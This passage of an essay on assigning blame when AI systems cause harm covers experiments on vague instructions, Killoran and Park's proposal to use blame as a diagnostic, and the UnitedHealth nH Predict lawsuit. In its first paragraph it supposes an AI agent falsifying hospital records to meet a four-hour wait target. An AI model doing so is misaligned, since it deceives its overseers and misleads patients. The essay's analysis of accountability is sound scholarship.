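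In the bank stories, participants rated Henry's blame at 87 when he ordered the hack but only 50 when he left the method to the system. A manager who tells an AI agent to keep waits under four hours, and doesn't ask how, might expect similar leniency if the agent falsifies the records. Köbis and colleagues' participants faced no punishment, so the experiments don't show that people give vague instructions to escape blame. But a law that punished managers only for wrongdoing they had explicitly ordered would reward the kind of instruction under which people cheated most. Ayres and Balkin's standard avoids this problem by judging managers against what a reasonable manager would have done.

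### Blame as information about failures

Scholars have often dismissed the habit of blaming machines as scapegoating. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, agree that AI systems can't be morally responsible, but they propose using the blame as a clue to what went wrong. If people complain that they don't know how a system works, its designers or the organisation using it may have explained it badly. If they complain that they couldn't change its decision, the system may have been given authority that a person should have kept. If they call the outcome unacceptable, the rules for designing and using the system may need to change.

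Killoran and Park's main example is a lawsuit that families brought against the American insurer UnitedHealth in 2023. The families allege that a program called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved, and that the company kept using it despite knowing it had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the program only guided human reviewers, who made every decision. Under Killoran and Park's approach, a patient's complaint that the algorithm refused to pay would give investigators a reason to find out how often the reviewers overruled the program, but it would not settle who was responsible.

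Killoran and Park propose this but don't test it. The bank experiments suggest that the amount of blame is a poor guide, since Henry's rating fell from 50 to 28 when the story described the same system as two parts. What people complain about is probably more useful than how strongly they blame someone. The proposal also concerns blame aimed at machines, so it could miss cases where an operator has become the moral crumple zone. If the dead woman's family blamed the nurse at the desk, the hospital should still ask whether the nurse could have changed the order of the list. If she was admitting forty patients an hour at the time, the hospital would learn something about its staffing from the complaint.
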